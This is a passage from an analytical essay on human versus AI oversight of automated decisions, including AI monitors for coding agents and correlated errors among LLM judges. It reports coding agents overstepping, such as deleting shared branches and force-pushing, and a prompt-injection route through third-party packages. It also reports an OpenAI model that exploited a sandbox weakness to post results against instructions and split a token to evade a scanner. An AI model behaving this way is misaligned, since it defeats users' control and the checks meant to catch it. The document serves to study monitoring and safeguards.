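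Screeners were also good at recognising serious cases that the tool had underrated. Among calls with a displayed score of 11–15, they investigated calls whose scores were too low about twice as often as the others. Some calls should have carried the mandatory label but had a displayed removal-risk score more than 12 points too low. Screeners still investigated these about as often as calls that carried the label. Later events suggest these were good decisions. After investigating calls in the 11–15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

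Screeners were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. The difference suggests that they could sometimes recognise a mistaken label, but more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no strong sign that screeners corrected overestimates. They cite a similar imbalance in a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

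In the Pennsylvania study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed. Even a correctly calculated score could be a poor guide to a child's safety, so the study shows that screeners could compensate for a calculation fault, but not that they could detect every mistake in the underlying model. A screener could reach the right decision without knowing that the tool was faulty, by reading the family's records and giving them more weight than the score.

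These officials probably did better than those in the other cases mainly because they had access to those records. They heard the allegation itself and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which was correct even when the tool's version was not. They also had time to do so and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label but still rejected a third of them, so they were able to disagree in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of these conditions and present them as likely explanations that still need testing.

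The structure of the Pennsylvania screeners' job may also have helped. They had to decide whether to investigate each call, and both answers were common, so they did not face the long runs of correct outputs that make people expect to find no errors. A Polish employment adviser, by contrast, received a decision the algorithm had already made, which stood unless the adviser changed it.

The screeners' success might not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who join after the tool's introduction will do as well, since they will not have practised without it. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants. Still, the study is a counterexample to the claim that officials cannot oversee algorithms. It supports a narrower version of Green's premise, that people cannot be relied on to correct an algorithm unless their organisation gives them the means.

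### Who takes the blame

Officials who lack those means may still have to answer for the system's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

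Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were serious, and paid less attention to how automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

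A person who fails to catch an automated system's error may deserve blame, but it can be unfair to blame only that person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators found that she had failed to watch the road, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, and punishing the driver did not fix either problem.

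How punishment affects oversight depends on which mistakes an organisation punishes. The EDPS notes that officials may be reluctant to override a system in case its recommendation later proves right. An official who wrongly overrides the system is solely responsible for the mistake, whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system. If managers punish only wrongful overrides, officials are safer agreeing with the system even when they suspect it is wrong. If managers punish officials for every harm that follows a decision, cautious officials may instead reject many good recommendations.

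In its checklist, the EDPS recommends that organisations respond to failures by looking for the underlying cause instead of someone to blame. It also recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system, without risking reprisal, when they suspect a widespread fault. This would give officials more of the control they need to meet their responsibilities. Gaube and colleagues warn that without enough control, oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

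### What error rates leave out

Catching errors is only one reason to have a person involved. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person can give reasons for a decision, treat the people it affects with respect, or be accountable for the result. They can also slow the process down, which may be useful when speed is dangerous. Green recognises the case for human review on grounds of dignity and due process, but his main argument is about whether reviewers can correct errors as policies expect them to.

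Due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before taking something from them, is older than these algorithms. In 1970, the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. A hearing lets someone explain facts missing from the file and requires an official to respond. It could therefore be valuable even if it rarely changed the outcome, and comparing error rates would not measure that value.

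But respect and fair treatment are better reasons for hearings and appeals than for having someone approve each decision in private. A doctor who rejects a claim in 1.2 seconds does not listen to the patient, and the patient may never learn that the doctor was involved. Green's criticism is strongest against private approval, so one can accept much of his argument and still insist on a right to a human hearing.

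Appeals also make errors easier to find. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims and 10 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 2% of the others, there will be about 25 appeals, of which 5 are justified. One in five of the cases reviewed will then be an error, instead of one in 100, which avoids much of the low-prevalence effect. The appellant will usually also have directed the reviewer to the right part of the file by pointing out what is wrong, perhaps with evidence that the system never had.

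Appeals do not help people who never file one. In the example, even a perfect reviewer would leave half of the errors in place. KFF, a health research organisation, studied private insurers in Medicare, the US government's health programme mainly for older people. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, but insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those appealed. These figures include decisions that involved no automation, and people probably appeal when they have a good case. Still, the figures suggest that many mistaken refusals stand because nobody challenges them. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would pay a bill rather than appeal.

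People can challenge a decision more effectively when they know how it was made. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. People can also challenge decisions by acting together. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that the algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change it. After days of public protest, the government went back to the teachers' grades. The protest succeeded partly because so many students received bad results on the same day,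 and a person who loses a benefit on their own has much less influence.

Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person review each decision. A minister or agency head can be held accountable for choosing an algorithm, setting the budget for checking it and deciding when to stop using it. Those choices often affect more people than anything a frontline reviewer does. If the reviewer cannot influence the outcome, naming them as responsible makes it harder to hold anyone to account for those choices.

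### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify why it is appropriate for the decision at all and present empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight is effective. Promising that an official will check every decision would not be enough. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

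The AI Act will require public bodies and some private companies to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, and to describe their human oversight. Describing who will review decisions is much easier than showing that those people will catch errors, and the Act does not require the public to approve that description.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) 2026 checklist for EU institutions suggests evidence an agency might collect: how many errors reviewers detect, how often they override the system and how often they disagree with one another. It also recommends periodically testing how well reviewers make decisions without the system. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, it says at least two people should review the case independently, with an agreed way to settle disagreements. EDPS presents these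 measures as ways to assess and improve oversight, not as a test of legal compliance.

The number of overrides alone would be misleading. In Poland a low rate probably reflected a lack of real authority, whereas in Kentucky many overrides may have made decisions less fair. An agency needs to know whether reviewers override the decisions that are wrong. The fault in Pennsylvania revealed this by accident, but an agency could test it deliberately by giving staff closed cases with planted errors in some of the scores. This would put nobody's benefits or family at risk, but staff would know that the decisions had no consequences and might be more or less careful than they are at work. De-Arteaga and colleagues give this as a reason to study real decisions as well.

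The EDPS also warns that human oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system. If a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before putting it into use. This advice is sensible, but it means that reviewers will mostly oversee systems that seldom fail, and people find errors hardest to catch when they are rare. An agency that tested its reviewers on a batch in which a third of the scores were wrong could therefore greatly overestimate how many errors they would catch in ordinary work.

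Under Green's proposal, a small agency may not be able to afford a proper trial, and every major update to the algorithm could require another one. Public approval could also become a formality, as human review has in some places. But an agency that uses human reviewers as a safeguard should expect to pay for testing them. An agency that wanted to use an AI monitor would need the same kind of evidence that it works, including how many errors it catches when errors are rare.

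## AI monitors in place of human approval

Companies that make AI coding agents have replaced much human approval with AI monitors, and some have published figures on how often those monitors fail. These figures are the closest available to the evidence a public agency would need before relying on an AI monitor.

### The proposal

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues say that checking every action an AI system takes would be too expensive, even if people with AI assistance could work out whether any given action was acceptable. Careful checks on a small share of actions may keep a system well behaved on average, but they can miss rare failures, particularly in unfamiliar situations. One increasingly popular solution, they write, is to "delegate oversight to another, cheaper AI system", which can score the overseen system's behaviour during training or monitor it in use.

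A cheap overseer will usually be less accurate than the expensive oversight it replaces, and less capable than the system it oversees. Shah and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchy in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable, expensive ones. The cheap monitor must then detect its own uncertainty, which language models do unreliably. It must also be most reliable in unfamiliar situations, because training will already have removed most of the overseen system's failures in common ones.

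Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had earlier proposed something similar called "AI checks and balances". His Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* is more concerned with deception than with cost. An AI system might become good at choosing actions whose problems people do not notice, but other AI systems could criticise its plans, audit its behaviour at random or look for security holes it might exploit. His longer essay, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, specifies that these systems should have different capabilities and incentives. For example, developers might reward one system for answers that people rate highly, and its auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

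Karnofsky thought this could fail if the AI systems coordinated against people, or if their arguments became too complicated for people to judge. He compared the second problem to an eight-year-old trying to decide which of two adults is lying. He disclosed that his wife is president and co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the first monitor described below.

Coding companies now use AI monitors mainly to catch mistakes and overreach without constantly interrupting the user.

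### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and by default it originally asked for permission each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate to approval fatigue.

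A high approval rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is fatigued, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an AI monitor called Auto-review that decides whether the agent may act outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

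Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. The same people can evidently say no when they have something substantial to consider. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Without an AI monitor, these users' commands would often run unchecked.

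### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with an AI monitor. Anthropic tuned the monitor mainly to catch agents that overstep while trying to help or misjudge how much an action will affect. In past incidents, agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to another system, and tried to alter a live database.

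Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it can exist on the user's computer, on a shared server or on both. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks the ones that look old and issues a command to delete them.

Many actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files without review because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since users can review those edits with version control, software that keeps a history of changes. Users' own narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The monitor reviews everything else, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files outside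 the project and tasks handed to helper agents. The command to delete the branches is a shell command, so the monitor reviews it.

The monitor is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version). It receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and instructions from Anthropic. The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders or turning off security logs, and a few exceptions. Users can add their own rules and list the servers and services they trust.

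Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor in case the agent talks it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The monitor also doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, because these may contain text written to hijack an AI system (prompt injection). A separate filter scans this material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks suspicious.

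Without these results, the monitor sometimes lacks relevant evidence. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the monitor's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. But the monitor was worse at catching overreach when Anthropic gave it the explanations and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions users had clearly requested.

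The monitor works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it objects, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs. In the example, the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the deletion would be hard to reverse. Anthropic lists this among the cases that auto mode should block.

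The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user what they meant. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user, it ends the session. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually tries once more without interrupting anyone.

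### How often it fails

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False-alarm rate, real actions | Miss rate, real overreach | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught.

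This trade-off is better than the one a more lenient first stage would have given. In signal detection theory, the false-alarm and miss rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for both stages together. Reasoning about the doubtful cases made the monitor better at telling bad actions from good ones. The exact values mean little, because the calculation assumes the usual bell curves and combines rates from two different sets of actions.

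The monitor missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If the monitor tends to miss the same subtle cases as people do, its true miss rate is higher. Anthropic also adjusted the first stage using these 52 cases, which could make the results look better than they would on new ones.

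### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program). The agent then force-pushes, which replaces the version on the server and may erase other people's work. The monitor identifies the force-push as risky but allows it because the user's request seems related. It can make the same mistake when a user has approved a similar action once before.

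The monitor needs to know what the user asked for, because deleting a folder may be dangerous in one session and what the user wanted in another. But the user's messages can also make an unauthorised action look authorised. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The user knows whether "clean up" included overwriting shared work, and could often answer the permission request in a moment if they read it. On this kind of error, a human reviewer has better evidence than the monitor but may not use it.

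*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. OwnYourAI's summary of the paper gives a miss rate of 81% in a test of 253 actions that changed something, and attributes this largely to file edits that never went to the monitor.

The tasks were ambiguous by design, so that figure does not estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. It does show how much the result depends on what counts as a miss. Anthropic leaves edits inside the project folder to version control, which helps only if the user later notices the unwanted change. Ji and colleagues counted what got through the whole system, whether or not the monitor had a chance to stop it.

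### What the text of a command leaves out

Even an action that reaches the monitor may have effects that its text doesn't reveal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". What this deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command may remove only temporary files in one project but the program's source code and entire history in another. A monitor that reads only the command would have to give the same verdict on both.

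The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes how an attacker could exploit this. A package of third-party code might include instructions to use a second package to download model files before running any tests. The command would look routine, but the second package would send the user's data to the attacker. Willison is not sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

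Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network disconnected and records what happens. A language model then receives a short report listing, for example, which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to contact another computer. Caper keeps the result if these effects fit the user's task. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

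Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. On 682 tasks in which an ordinary coding request could lead to harm, harm occurred 6.7% of the time with Caper and between 14.8% and 21.2% of the time with the others. On 102 tasks in which the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and between 35.3% and 94.1% with the others. They also made a harmless twin of each of these 102 tasks, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Caper blocked 1% of the twins, whereas text-based monitors tended to block both the dangerous commands and their twins.

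The researchers tested their own system, partly on tasks they had designed. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the monitor, so its results may differ from those of the version Anthropic ships. Caper also cannot undo anything that happens outside the saved environment, which makes it less useful for commands meant to publish a website or change a live database. Still, the results suggest that the monitor misses some problems because the text it reads lacks the necessary evidence, so a more capable monitor reading the same text could not catch them either.

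Anthropic has since supplied some of this evidence. By August 2026, auto mode checked whether code was going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic also designed it never to approve sending data or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

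Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. To support the change, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and human approval.

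Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about how they handled permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

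The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

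In the table, the testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%). Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Chance would rarely produce a gap between 6 and 16 if all 1,053 cases were independent. They may not have been, because many testers may have seen the same command, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. The gap probably arose because some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the monitor. Their errors were therefore correlated, and a person who approves requests out of habit is a poor backup for the monitor. The study cannot show whether the monitor shares the blind spots of the agent it watches, because the researchers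 inserted the dangerous commands themselves.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This directly supports two premises of the argument for AI oversight, that people get worse at checking when errors are rare and that an AI monitor does not tire. The decline could reflect tiredness, growing trust in the agent or the rarity of dangerous commands, and the study did not separate these causes.

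However, fatigue that built up during the session explains only a small part of the testers' failure. Even early on, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept to that rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143. Most of those who approved the command may have brought the habit of approving commands from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

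### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users let it work for longer without interruption. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, which reduces the risk of bias, but Anthropic could still have chosen a type of danger that its monitor was good at catching. It also didn't publish a false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison, which matters because a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests auto mode is far more selective than that, but it comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

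The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they wouldn't have lost any work by making a mistake. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic has some evidence from real users, who did have something at stake. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with human approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept human approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred in each mode overall.

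Outside organisations have tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic improved the monitor, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed.

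Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He also points out that the monitor would have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study.

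A more basic objection is that people who approve almost everything out of habit are a low standard for comparison. The study shows that auto mode is much better than they are, but it doesn't compare auto mode with a reviewer who reads each command. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who approve every action carefully, and that it cannot simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

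Whether the low standard matters depends on who would otherwise do the checking. A developer working alone who clicks through hundreds of requests is probably much like the testers, and someone who has turned off the checks already has no human review. For both, the monitor is an improvement even if it misses one dangerous action in six. A bank that changes its payment system once a week could have an engineer review each change carefully, and the study gives no reason to think auto mode would do better than that engineer.

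When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. People are more likely to do this well if they have few changes to review and each one is substantial, as with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Someone who goes back to approving every command would lose the benefit of the monitor and could soon return to approving requests without checking them.

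### OpenAI's monitors for single actions and long tasks

OpenAI's Auto-review has much the same purpose as auto mode, but Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox. The agent can work freely inside it and needs approval to do anything outside. A separate agent decides whether to approve by considering the request, what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, all of which would have interrupted someone under human approval, and rejected 7. In 4 of those cases the first agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user.

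OpenAI's Auto-review rejected 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, so it missed about one in ten. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% in March, but those cases were real, so the two figures do not show which monitor is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving actions. They also warn that it offers little protection against an AI system that hides its intentions, because such a system could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

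OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem from internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly.

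In another case, a security scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A reviewer who examined these steps one at a time might have accepted each of them.

OpenAI suspended use of the model and built a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions as it happens. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a safety limit or a restriction set by the user. When it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue. Auto mode also receives the agent's earlier actions, but its task is to decide whether to allow the next one.

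OpenAI tested its safeguards by repeating a small number of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reported in July 2026 that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and that everything they missed was of low severity. It did not publish a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. One of these misses was a command to shut down every process the model could reach on a machine, which did no harm because it timed out before it ran. Like planted errors, the tasks covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

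OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards over the next several weeks, though that record would not include undetected evasion. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning them to interrupt users less. If the monitor pauses too many harmless sessions, users may get into the habit of resuming them without looking.

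## Whether the overseer makes the same mistakes as the system it oversees

The fourth premise of the argument for AI oversight is that an AI monitor's mistakes differ enough from those of the system it watches for the monitor to catch that system's errors. The two can fail on the same cases without deliberately cooperating (deliberate cooperation is a separate risk). They will tend to make the same mistake if they learned the same falsehood or read the same inaccurate record.

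### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers examine the same set of errors, and each misses a share m of them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability m². If their misses have a correlation of r, the probability is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the covariance, which is how much more often both checkers miss the same error than they would if their misses were independent. When both checkers have the same miss rate m, each one's misses have a variance of m(1 − m), and the covariance is r times that. The results for m = 10% are below.

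| Correlation r | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many errors get past both as when their misses are independent. The second checker still catches nearly half of the errors the first missed, so it helps, but much less than its 10% miss rate suggests.

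When checkers tend to make the same mistakes, each added checker helps less than the one before. By a standard approximation, the average verdict of n checkers carries as much information as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two checkers' errors. If r is 0.5, ten checkers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two.

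The first formula also applies to a monitor and the system it oversees, with the system's error as the first "miss" and the monitor's failure to notice it as the second.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two AI systems are right or wrong together makes accurate systems look more alike than they are. Two independent systems that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A measure called error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues developed for image recognition, corrects for this:

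(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

If the two systems actually match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. This equals r above when both systems are equally accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed this measure in two ways to create CAPA. CAPA counts two models as disagreeing if they choose different wrong answers. It also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so a model that puts 51% on the first option and one that puts 49% on it almost agree, even though their top choices differ. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean they make more of the same mistakes.

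Oversight depends heavily on whether the two systems choose the same wrong answer. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a monitor answers each question itself and approves the system's answer if the two match. If the monitor is also 90% accurate and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, it will also get 55 of those 100 questions wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. At that rate, the monitor would approve 33 of the 100 errors. If its mistakes were independent and its wrong answers random, it would approve about three.

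### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between models distorts their judgment of each other by having nine models grade other models' written answers to hard questions in 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. Each question also had a multiple-choice version with a known answer, which the researchers used to measure every model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

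All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since models that resembled the judges also tended to be more accurate. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%.

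Evaluators already knew that AI judges favour their own answers, and often respond by choosing a different model as the judge. These results suggest that switching models is not enough if the new judge makes similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge comparing a model's answers with its own accepts wrong answers that they share, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong, so it underrates more accurate models. A monitor weaker than the system it oversees could therefore raise false alarms when the system has acted correctly.

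Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. The results also suggest that a weaker overseer can correctly answer some questions that a stronger system gets wrong. On questions that the small model answered correctly but the larger model still got wrong after training on the true answers, the larger model was right 42% of the time when trained on the small model's labels instead.

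None of this proves that similarity causes the bias or limits the gains. A proper test would require making one model less similar to another without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

### Whether better models share more errors

Both 2025 studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

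Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the second, a pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same developer, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing an overseer from a different developer would have done little to offset the effect of higher accuracy.

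Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. The three judges were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the approximation above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

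The leading models shared far fewer errors with five small open-weight models, whose average correlation with them was 0.07. But the small models were only 66% accurate. On this dataset, the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the leading judges 68.0%. An organisation that wants a less similar overseer may have to accept a less accurate one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the task.

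In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar loss of independence in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

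### Faulty answer keys and other reasons for caution

Some of these shared errors may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, every model that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question for which the key listed B and every model answered D. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) presents a way to flag suspicious questions in widely used tests, and 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective.

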